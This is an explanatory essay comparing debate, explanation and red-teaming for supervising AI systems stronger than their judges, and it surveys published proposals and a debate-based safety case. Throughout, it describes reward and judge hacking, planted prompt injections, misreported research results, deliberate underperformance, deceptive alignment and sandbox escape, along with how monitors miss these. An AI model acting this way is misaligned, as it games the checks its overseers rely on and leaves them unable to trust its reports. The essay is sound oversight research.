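# Combining debate, explanation and red-teaming to supervise AI systems stronger than their evaluators

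## Why strong AI systems are hard to supervise, and three ways to help the supervisor

Scalable oversight is supervision meant to stay accurate when the supervised AI is more capable than its supervisor. The supervisor, or judge, is the human or weaker AI that decides, for example, whether a summary is accurate or whether a program does what the customer asked for. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the supervised AI and the judge. When the gap is small, the judge can evaluate the work by reading it. As the gap grows, the judge relies more on surface signs such as fluency and a confident tone, which wrong answers can also have.

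In 2016, Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as how to train AI systems with limited human attention. Bowman and colleagues restated it in 2022 for systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives both definitions, reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI company using a protocol for this kind of supervision in production. The evidence about these methods therefore comes almost entirely from theory and experiments.

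### How a verdict becomes a reward

Developers train language models on the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person picks the best. People are too slow to read everything a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the person would pick. The reward model scores new answers in bulk, and the training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the appeal of this approach with a robot doing a backflip. A person may not know how to control the robot's joints but can still tell a good backflip from a bad one.

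Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model instead of a person to judge answers. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a written list of principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes these principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment. The AI judge is cheap and does not get tired, but it may make the same mistake on every answer of the same kind. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the related point that AI agents set to monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

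Under either arrangement, training raises the judge's opinion of the answers, whether or not that opinion is right. The reward is *r = q + e*, where *q* is the real quality of an answer and *e* is the judge's error. Some of *e* is noise, such as a bored rater clicking the wrong button, and roughly cancels over many comparisons, but errors that recur in the same circumstances do not. If raters regularly overlook a certain kind of mistake, answers containing it have a positive *e*, and training makes those answers more common, just as it would if their *q* were higher.

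Suppose a coding assistant can solve 60 out of 100 tasks, and the judge reads its programs but never runs them. On the other 40 tasks, the assistant gets no reward for admitting failure, while a program that merely looks right has a one in four chance of approval. Training will therefore favour writing such programs on all 40 tasks. The judge then approves 70 programs, of which 60 work. With further training, the faulty programs become more convincing and approvals climb towards 100, but the number of working programs stays at 60. A developer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell this from real progress.

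This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how reward is assigned, without doing the intended task. Judge hacking is the narrower term for exploiting the judge's errors. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists a close relative, specification gaming, and gives the example of an agent that marks a task complete without having solved it. A system can learn such behavior without planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever scored well. The problem gets worse as the capability gap between system and judge widens, partly because the judge can follow less of the work and partly because a stronger system can produce more kinds of wrong answer that look right.

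Some small-scale evidence suggests that hearing a single persuasive argument does little to protect a judge from rewarding false answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tests a toy version of RLHF in which a stronger model argues for one answer to a school maths problem and is scored by how probable a weaker model then finds that answer. The score advantage for arguing the true answer over a false one was no larger than with a judge that heard no argument and rewarded agreement with its own first guess. This is only weak evidence, because the experiment used 100 questions and models from 2024, and it told the models which side to argue instead of training them on the scores.

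### Training signal or check at the time of use

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also distinguish two uses of oversight. It can supply a training signal, so that honest work receives the highest reward. It can also catch bad outputs after training, when somebody is about to rely on the answer.

Debate was originally a training method. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the model can answer the question directly, without a debate. A single wrong verdict among many thousands does little harm during training, but a consistent bias in the verdicts does a lot.

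*LLM Wardens* (2026) gives an example of supervision during use. A second model watches a conversation between a user and a possibly misaligned model, and after each turn it either sends the user a private warning or stays silent. A single missed problem at this stage can do serious harm. Syed and colleagues note that an agent with access to a financial account or a clinical workflow can turn an ordinary model error into an action that is difficult to reverse, and that such agents take many steps between human checks.

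A method that works well as a filter on finished answers may work badly as a training reward. For example, a detector that spots 95% of invented citations is useful as a filter. But if the developer uses its verdict as the reward, training pushes the model towards the 5% of inventions that the detector misses, and the 95% figure no longer describes how well the detector works on that model's answers. Some designs therefore include a held-back check, a test whose results never serve as a training signal, so that training doesn't optimise the model to pass it.

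### Debate, explanation and red-teaming

Debate is a game in which AI systems with opposed rewards argue before a judge, who picks a winner. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed it in a 2018 paper and illustrated it with the choice of a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard only the proposals would choose it. The first system then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide by settling this one dispute, without having to compare every possible destination.

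An explanation is an account of an answer, or of why a system produced it, that helps the judge check the answer. A mechanic who says that the brakes need replacing can hold the worn pad next to a new one, so that a customer who knows nothing about cars can compare the two. But the mechanic may have recommended the job because the garage pays a commission on brakes. The worn pad would then be a good reason for the repair but not the cause of the recommendation. A faithful explanation reports the actual cause. Syed and colleagues list unfaithful explanations as a known failure of current agents, whose stated reasoning can differ from the computation behind the output. The use of explanation for oversight grew out of two lines of research. Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations and weights to work out what it is doing internally. Researchers on self-critique, such as Saunders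 and colleagues in 2022, train models to write down the flaws in their own answers for a human evaluator to read.

Red-teaming is a search for inputs, situations or strategies that make a system or its supervision fail. Parents who fit a childproof catch to a cupboard and then let their toddler try to open it for ten minutes are red-teaming the catch. If the toddler gets in, they know that the catch can fail, but if not, they know only that it held against this toddler for ten minutes. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it for attacking their own employer's or client's systems to find the weak points first, and AI developers took up the practice and many of the attacks. Syed and colleagues describe a test in which Zhan and colleagues ran 1,054 cases against 30 agents that use tools, planting hostile instructions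 in the material that the agents read. An agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, followed the planted instructions in roughly one case in four.

### The asymmetry between making and checking

All three methods depend on finding or checking a flaw being easier than producing the work. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to solve. Computer scientists formalise a related idea with the classes P and NP, which are roughly the problems whose answers a computer can find quickly and the problems whose answers it can check quickly. Irving and colleagues use this analogy to sort tasks by how much help the judge needs. On the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate what to do. On others, like the backflip, the person can only recognise success. On harder tasks still, the person cannot tell good work from bad until somebody points out the flaw. The supposed flaw may have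 an answer, as the passport did, and that answer may have an answer too.

In a debate, the opponent finds the flaws, so the judge only has to check them. An explanation can break the work into pieces small enough to check one at a time. A red team needs to find only one successful attack, and it can do so without being able to build the system it breaks.

This asymmetry is an assumption and may not hold. Irving and colleagues claim a version of it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In some settings it seems false. A forecast of how a new tax will affect employment over twenty years takes a minute to write and twenty years to check. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight is hardest to scale on tasks like this, which are easy to perform but hard to verify.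 A false step in a long derivation also takes almost no effort to include but may take an opponent days to find. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when neither the opponent nor the judge can find the false step with reasonable effort. A judge may also see a real flaw without recognizing it as one.

It seems more useful to ask how large the capability gap can be while the asymmetry still holds than to ask whether it holds in general. Engels and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, studied how the probability of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate, and giving the weaker overseer more computing power, as common approaches, but says they might not scale to superhuman systems.

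### Research mathematics in 2026

The capability gap is a practical problem even in mathematics, where proofs exist to let other people check results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from a model that the company had not released. The batch contained 722 manuscripts, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the results without a Lean version may contain errors.

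Human referees, who have hundreds of papers to get through, must therefore still judge more than half of the main results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error the day after the release, and that it revised 14 others. Confirming a sign error may take minutes once somebody points to the line, but finding the line is harder. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes current models burying a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. In the same article, the mathematician Litt estimates that in the first round of First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems, the models together solved perhaps eight but also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

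When a proof has a Lean version, a computer checks the logic for gaps, but someone still has to make sure that the computer checked what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

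Checking went better for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof made with the company's model Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls too much for any human to digest. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, and separate checkers then passed the proof. Mathematicians thus have good grounds to accept a proof that, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked, no human yet fully understands. This was possible because Mathlib already had an exact statement of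 the hypothesis. A legal opinion or a plan for a drug trial has no such statement to check against, so a judge who lacks the expertise to assess one cannot rely on a proof checker instead.

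## What debate, explanation and red-teaming each establish

Empirical AI research has no proof checker either. Suppose a company asks an AI research agent to build a safety filter that blocks its chatbot's harmful replies before users see them. The agent reports that, on a set of hostile prompts, the filter cut the failure rate from 8% to 1%, where a failure is a harmful reply that reaches the user. The overseers have the report, the code and the logs, but they cannot repeat all the work.

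Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a similar arrangement. Their agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps twelve hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. Such a paper can mislead its readers in ordinary ways. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested automated research systems and found that some of their papers did not disclose that the evaluation used only part of the data, or data the system had generated itself. The agent in the example may have measured the 1% properly, or it may have left out the prompts the filter handled badly.

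Two AI systems are involved here, the filter and the agent that built it. Whether the filter works and why the agent reported that it works are separate questions, and debate, explanation and red-teaming differ partly in which of these questions they help answer.

### Debate: is the claim correct?

In a debate, the overseers test one claim. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalizes this as a judge deciding whether the transcript of the debate proves that the answer to a question *x* is the proposed answer *y*. Here *x* is how the filter affected the failure rate, and *y* is that it cut the rate from 8% to 1%. An opposing AI reads the code and the logs, and earns its reward if the judge rejects the claim. If the agent dropped some prompts between the two tests, the opponent can point to the two lines in the log that give the number of prompts, and the judge only has to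 compare them.

In theory, debate can settle very hard questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But this result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Buhl and colleagues consider it unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

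They also describe how debate could reach the wrong result. A true claim may lose if its defender has no step-by-step argument for it. For example, an experienced researcher may rightly expect a filter to hold up because she has seen hundreds of filters, yet be unable to spell out why. A false claim may win if a word changes its meaning during the argument. In the part about the 8%, "failure" could mean any harmful reply, while in the part about the 1% it could mean only a reply that an automatic grader flagged. A judge who sees only one of the parts will not notice the change.

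Even if debate works as intended, it does not guarantee that any single verdict is correct. Buhl and colleagues argue that debate training could cap the proportion of wrong outputs if several assumptions hold, including that the model does not deliberately underperform during training. They therefore restrict their argument to settings where a few mistakes cannot do much harm.

A correct verdict can also leave out what the overseers most need to know. Suppose the filter does cut failures from 8% to 1%, but also blocks a third of harmless replies. The claim is true, so the agent deserves to win the debate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might not catch claims that are true but misleading. Holland, Zhu and Xue make a more general point in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026): a correct verdict does not determine which true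 arguments the debaters use or how they frame them.

### Explanation: why does the answer hold, or why did the system give it?

The overseers may want to know why the filter lowers the failure rate. Perhaps it recognises harmful requests that users disguise as fiction. Or they may want to know why the agent reported 1%. Perhaps it measured the rate carefully, or perhaps its training rewarded impressive results. They could have an excellent explanation of how the filter works and still not know why the agent reported that figure.

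When a question is about the agent itself, the explanation has to be faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising the contrast between faithful explanations and those that are merely plausible to readers. Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's behaviour, so they test explanations by checking their predictions.

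Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, test explanations of a model's behaviour by editing its prompts. In one case, the model Gemma gave the range of a short function's random output as 2 to 9, when it was really 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. If so, neutral names should remove it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 out of 30 replies with the original names and in 1 out of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

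This is a good explanation of a wrong answer. It establishes why Gemma said 9 but gives no evidence about whether 9 was right. Similarly, the overseers might learn that the agent reported 1% because that figure was in its log, and still not know whether the log covered every prompt.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of its answer helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. It subtracts the second model's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it, because the second model can often guess the new answer from the old one. By this measure, models' explanations of their own answers help. Karvonen and colleagues, however, find the explanations written by their own investigating agent "often compelling" but think many are partly wrong or miss important causes, so they use only the measured effects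 of the edits as ground truth.

### Red-teaming: how can the system fail?

A red team could attack the filter directly, without using the report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key advantage of red teams over fixed benchmarks is that they can adapt their tests to the specific system. For example, a red team could write to the chatbot in Welsh, or spread a harmful request over ten innocent-looking messages. It could also attack the agent by setting it research tasks where the honest result is disappointing and a fake one is easy to produce.

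*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that researchers lack consensus on the scope of red-teaming and how to assess it, and argues that many exercises focus on the model and neglect the larger system around it. In the example, that system includes the overseers. A red team could test them by sending them reports with planted errors and counting how many they approve.

Anyone can rerun a successful attack, which makes it unusually solid evidence that the filter can fail. But the agent never claimed that the filter was perfect, and a harmful reply that gets through is compatible with a 1% failure rate. To show that the rate is higher in practice, the overseers would have to know how often such prompts occur. Schwettmann (2025) makes a similar point in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, where she says that techniques for finding situations that trigger a behaviour do not show how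 likely those situations are in the real world. She still considers the search essential, because overseers need to keep measuring how close a deployed system is to failure as well as whether its answers are accurate.

| Method | Question answered | Object examined | What the AI player is rewarded for | Form of the output | Typical error | What a null result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Is this claim correct? | One claim and the evidence for it | Winning the judge's verdict | A verdict and a transcript | The judge accepts a false claim whose flaw nobody exposed | This opponent did not persuade this judge that the claim is wrong |
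| Explanation | Why does the answer hold, or why did the system give it? | The grounds for the answer, or the process behind it | Ideally, accurate predictions; in practice, often the reader's approval | An account that someone can test | A plausible account that leaves out the real cause | Very little, until somebody tests a prediction |
| Red-teaming | How can this system fail? | The system's behaviour on cases that the red team chooses | Producing a confirmed failure | A failing case that others can rerun | Missing a rare failure | This search found no failure, which limits the failure rate only for similar cases |

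### What to conclude when nobody finds a problem

Of the three methods, red-teaming has the best-developed account of what a null result means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, since red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a null result provides. Kaur is the sole author, is affiliated with a security company's research lab, and describes the mathematics as elementary.

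If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the overseers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, but they cannot conclude that it is zero. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so the overseers cannot assume that a clean result in English holds in Welsh without further reason to think the two are alike.

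A red team that adapts its attacks needs a different calculation. Someone who tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial and not a hundred. Let *q*₁ be the probability that such a campaign finds harm when the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it finds harm when the model is acceptable. If *n* independent campaigns find nothing, they multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

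((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. But if the red team reports success against almost any model, even a safe one, so that *q*₀ = 0.85, the same unsuccessful campaign lowers the odds by only a third. A high success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust a clean result. To estimate *q*₁, the red team has to run the campaign against a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur finds that AI companies often build such models but almost never report how the campaign did against them.

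Kaur does not apply this reasoning to debate, but it seems to carry over. An unrebutted claim deserves more trust if the opponent usually exposes false claims of that kind, which overseers can test by giving the opponent false claims to rebut. The opponent may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. The argument may be so obfuscated that the opponent cannot locate the flaw, or the opponent may know a good counterargument and not use it. Buhl and colleagues discuss such withholding as exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them.

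Of the three methods, an unchallenged explanation supports the weakest conclusion. A debate opponent has an incentive to look for mistakes, whereas the reader of an explanation may find it convincing without checking it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

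An explanation is stronger evidence for an answer if somebody has tested it and it held up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a person accepts an AI's answer only on the basis of passed checks. The assurance this gives depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Users of the protocol must supply both figures.

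### Steinhardt's taxonomy

In 2026, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, sorted the questions that an overseer might have about an AI system into a three-by-three grid. The overseer can ask what happened, what could have happened, and why it happened. Each question can concern the system's behaviour, its internal representations (the patterns of activation inside the model) or its training data. Applied to the research agent, the grid might look like this:

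| | What happened? | What could have happened? | Why did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which prompts did the agent leave out of the test? | On which tasks would the agent fake a result? | Would the agent still have reported 1% if nobody had asked for a large improvement? |
| Internal representations | Which concepts were active while the agent wrote its report? | Which inputs would activate a concept such as deception? | Which internal features led the agent to write "1%"? |
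| Training data | Does the data include papers that report only favourable results? | What further training would make the agent fake results? | Which training examples made the agent report results in this way? |

Steinhardt argues that most of these questions have answers that are harder to find than to check, and gives the example of prompts that make a coding assistant insert malware.

Debate by itself belongs in the top-left cell, because debaters can argue from the logs about what the agent did. They can also argue about whether the filter works, though that is a question about the agent's product. Questions in the other eight cells require evidence that argument cannot supply. For example, somebody has to give the agent another task to learn what it would do on it, and has to change the circumstances and see whether the report changes to learn why the agent reported 1%. Debaters who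 see only text cannot work out the activations or the training data from a transcript. If somebody else collects the evidence, a debate can help the judge interpret it, whichever cell it comes from.

Red-teaming covers the middle column. Most red teams search for inputs that produce a particular behaviour, and Transluce trains AI agents to do this. A team with access to the model's internals can also search for inputs that produce a particular internal state, and a team that can retrain the model can search for training data that makes it misbehave.

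Explanation covers the right-hand column. Some interpretability tools, including explainer models that Transluce has trained, describe what is active inside a model, so they belong under "what happened". Karvonen and colleagues found evidence that it is hard to get from there to "why". They gave a predictor model three tools for reading activations and asked it to forecast whether an edit to a prompt would change the target model's behaviour. None of the tools made it more accurate than the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour but seldom connected them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the concept caused the behaviour appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

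*Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) later described an AI assistant for answering such questions. Steinhardt wants it to find important situations where a model deliberately underperforms, which belongs in the middle column. He also wants it to determine whether a model's chain of thought contributed to its answer or only rationalised it afterwards, which belongs in the right column. In both cases, the assistant should back its answer with reliable experiments.

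The columns also roughly match the stages of oversight that Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe in *Loss of Oversight*. Overseers audit a model before deployment to learn what it might do, monitor what it does in operation, and investigate incidents afterwards to find the cause.

### Can a winning argument serve as an explanation?

Syed and colleagues describe debate as asking a person to judge "competing explanations". A judge who wants to know why the filter works may learn part of the explanation from the winning argument, and an argument that survived a hostile opponent is probably worth more than one that nobody attacked. But the explanation is likely to be incomplete. In the recursive form of debate that Buhl and colleagues describe, the debaters follow one path through the tree of possible arguments, because exploring every path would be impractical. The judge could hear a long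 dispute about whether the automatic grader was reliable and learn nothing about how the filter works.

The winning argument does not reliably show why the agent reported 1%. A debater's reward depends on the verdict, so training favours whatever reasons best persuade the judge. An agent that reported 1% because its training rewarded large improvements might defend the figure by citing the size of the test. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that people who receive an explanation want to understand how the system reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is correct.

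The overseers could test the substitution by checking whether the winning argument helps them predict what the agent would report in other circumstances, such as if the company had asked for a failed filter to use as a comparison. If it does not, they have a verdict on the claim but no explanation of the agent's behaviour. A verdict is enough for some purposes. For example, the protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* lets a person verify a claim without seeing how the model arrived at it.

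### Can a critic's objections serve as a red team?

Using a critic does not replace red-teaming. Both look for faults, but a red team chooses its own cases, while a critic examines an answer that somebody else has supplied. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and the critic's argument about it, and uses these to decide the answer's reward.

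A critic who reads the filter report might object that all the test prompts were in English. That objection should lower the judge's confidence, but it doesn't establish whether the filter fails in French. To test this, a red team would write French prompts and run them. The filter could fail in French even if every sentence of the report were accurate and an honest critic therefore had nothing to say.

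Critics are also limited by the material they are given. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system where several AI critics check code, charts and final outputs. In 41 sessions, all the critics approved the work but the user rejected it. The critics lacked information they needed, such as what the user meant by a badly worded request or which chart colours the user preferred. The paper estimates that another critic as effective as the one that checks final outputs would have caught only about six of these cases. A red team would not have known the users' colour preferences either, but it can collect evidence beyond the material it is given.

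The developer can still give the critic's objections to the red team as suggestions for where to attack. The objection about English becomes a finding about the filter once someone writes a French prompt that gets a harmful reply past it.

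## Published proposals that combine them

Researchers have published fuller ways to combine these methods than informally passing a critic's objections to a red team. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), written while he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares several. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built a safety case sketch around debate, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. These are plans rather than accounts of working systems. They have most of their components in common but differ in how they use evidence from inside the model. Hubinger lets debaters use it against each other, Buhl and colleagues would use it to check that debate training worked, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues would keep some of it out of training.

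### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger splits the problem of building a safe model into two questions. The first, outer alignment, is whether the developer would like the result if a model pursued the reward the developer set. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces a model that pursues that reward rather than some other objective.

Suppose the research agent that built the safety filter earns its reward when the overseers approve its report. A false report can win approval, so the objective itself is faulty, which is an outer alignment problem. Now suppose the overseers never make mistakes, so only true reports earn a reward. The agent might still have learned some other goal, such as getting more computing power, and write true reports only because it expects the developer to retrain it otherwise. It would behave perfectly until it had a good opportunity to pursue that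 goal. This is usually called deceptive alignment, and Hubinger worries about it in almost every proposal.

Debate mostly addresses the training objective (outer alignment), since its purpose is to make the judge's verdicts good enough to train on. It gives much less assurance about the goals the trained debaters actually have (inner alignment). Hubinger thought that earlier work had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment, so each proposal in his collection has a component for both. He also considers whether a developer with a reasonable lead over its competitors could use each proposal without losing that lead, and whether the resulting system could do what people want advanced AI to do. He warns that he chose one version of each idea, which its inventors might not endorse.

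### Debaters who can inspect each other

In a proposal by Hubinger, a developer trains a model called Alice to win debates against a copy of itself called Bob, in front of a human judge. Alice chooses which answer to defend, and Bob has to defend the next most likely one. Hubinger extends this ordinary debate setup with cross-examination, which he takes from Barnes and Christiano, and with transparency tools, which most researchers now call interpretability tools.

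Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, and the judge sees the answers. The copy has no access to the later argument, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. If Alice changed the meaning of "failure" partway through the debate about the filter, Bob can ask copies from before and after the change what the word means, and show the judge the two different answers.

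The transparency tools let each debater examine the other's activations. If Bob finds signs that Alice was planning to mislead the judge, Bob can present them and win the debate. Cross-examination lets Bob inspect copies of Alice from any earlier point, including the moment when Alice chose its answer. The judge sees the arguments and any internal evidence the debaters present, and does not have to search through activations alone. The debaters are rewarded only for winning the verdict, not for using the tools. After training, the developer uses the first debater's answer.

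The hope is that debaters who can win by exposing deception will look for it, so that the same training improves the objective and guards against inner failures. Hubinger warns that honesty may not be the winning strategy, because some positions are harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth. An argument with many steps, for instance, gives the opponent many places to attack even if every step is sound. He also has doubts about the inspections. Bob often has to argue for an answer that it does not believe, so it is hard to write a rule against deception that Bob would not break just by debating. The debaters must also learn how to inspect a model, that inspection wins debates, and what deception looks like inside one. They can hardly learn the last of these without examples, and making examples means making deceptive models, which the developer wants to avoid.

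The shortage of examples seems less serious now than it did in 2020. Researchers deliberately train models to misbehave, called "model organisms", so that they can study them. Shah and colleagues suggest using deceptive ones to study AI lie detectors, though deception planted by a researcher may look different from deception a model learned by itself. The quality of the tools is probably the bigger worry. If a debater's tools added as little to the transcript as the ones Karvonen and colleagues tested, the debater might have little to show the judge.

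### Inspecting the model occasionally, or training it to pass inspection

Two other proposals both start from a training method called imitative amplification and differ only in what the developer does with the result of an inspection. In imitative amplification, a person answers a question with help from a model *M*, perhaps by breaking "Does this filter work?" into smaller questions and giving some of them to *M*. Hubinger writes Amp(*M*) for the person and the model working together. The developer trains *M* to imitate the answers that Amp(*M*) gives. The person and the improved *M* can then answer harder questions together, and *M* learns to imitate those answers too.

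Under intermittent oversight, Amp(*M*) also inspects *M* each time the developer updates the model that *M* is learning to imitate. The person, with *M*'s help, reads *M*'s internals and searches for inputs that would make *M* do something catastrophic. This inspection combines explanation with red-teaming, and its result does not enter the training loss. If the person finds a problem, the developer can fix it or try another approach.

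Relaxed adversarial training puts the result of the inspection into the loss. Amp(*M*) estimates the probability *p* that *M* will do something catastrophic, and training reduces this estimate at the same time as it improves the imitation. One way to write the total loss is

*L* = *L*(imitation) + *λp*,

where *λ* is a weight that the developer has to choose.

In ordinary adversarial training, a red team finds an input on which the model misbehaves, and the developer trains the model to behave well on it. Shah and colleagues explain why a developer might relax the requirement to find an actual input. A deceptive model could misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of a very large number. The red team cannot work out the factors, so it cannot write the input that would expose the model. But it might be able to set the model's activations directly to a state that represents having seen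 the factors, and the developer could then train on that state. The red team must choose these states carefully, because some would represent a belief that the developer wants the harmful action.

Hubinger sees advantages in both intermittent oversight and relaxed adversarial training. With intermittent oversight, *M* trains for a while between inspections, so it may become deceptive and start hiding it before anybody looks. Because *M* never trains on the inspection, its internals may also be so hard to read that it never passes. Relaxed adversarial training pushes against deception from the beginning, but it takes much more of the overseer's time. It also rewards the model for having internals that look harmless to the overseer, so it may produce a model whose internals only look that way.

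The overseer in both designs is at least as capable as the model that *M* learned to imitate. This is reassuring, but *M* may compress what it learned and end up more capable than the model it copied. Even a more capable overseer could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find. Hubinger therefore suggests that the overseer look for a simpler property that would rule deception out, and he proposes myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the person would have said, without considering the consequences, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone. This approach remains a suggestion, and he expects it to be harder to apply to systems that learn from the long-term results of their actions.

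In a further proposal based on this scheme, the developer trains *M* simultaneously to imitate Amp(*M*), to help Amp(*M*) do well at some task, and to reduce the overseer's estimate of catastrophe. The task could be the debate game. *M* would then have to learn to present information so that a person can use it, which might make *M* easier to oversee. *M* might instead learn to trick the person, since it is rewarded for changing what the person does.

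The last proposal in the collection gives explanation the biggest role. The developer trains an agent, *π*, in some environment, and trains *M* to give a person the information they need to predict what *π* will do. *M*'s score depends on whether the predictions come true, which avoids rewarding an explanation merely for pleasing its reader. With *M*'s help, the person also estimates whether *π* will do anything catastrophic, and training reduces that estimate. The developer then discards *π* and deploys only *M*. As Hubinger points out, however, *π* still exists during training. A capable and deceptive *π* could choose its actions to influence what *M* learns, or break out of its sandbox.

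### A safety case with debate at its centre

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched what a developer would have to show before using a debate-trained agent to do AI research in a sealed data centre. Another copy of the system, which they call the oracle, advises the company's researchers but cannot run code. The sketch covers only the agent. The oracle would need its own argument, since it might manipulate the people it talks to, and the developer would also have to show that the two copies together are no more dangerous than each one separately.

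The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers, except in a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small after deployment.
4. In this setting, so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim means that the two debaters have come close to an equilibrium, where neither could win more by changing its strategy. A developer can see that the rewards have stopped rising, but they would also stop if the agent were exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that would earn it large rewards. The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, which are evidence that this isn't happening.

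Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for showing that a debating agent is not holding back, most of which use red-teaming or evidence from inside the model. The developer could freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. The developer could also have a trusted model make many attempts at each debate and keep the best, which gives a minimum for how much a well-trained agent should have discovered. Or researchers could look in the agent's weights for signs that some further training data would have an unusually large effect on reward. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that the solution will need new techniques for looking inside models. They say that they do not yet know how to get robust guarantees, and call this a major gap. They are still optimistic about the direction, partly because the developer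 would only have to show that the agent is trying as hard as it can to win, without defining vague notions such as scheming.

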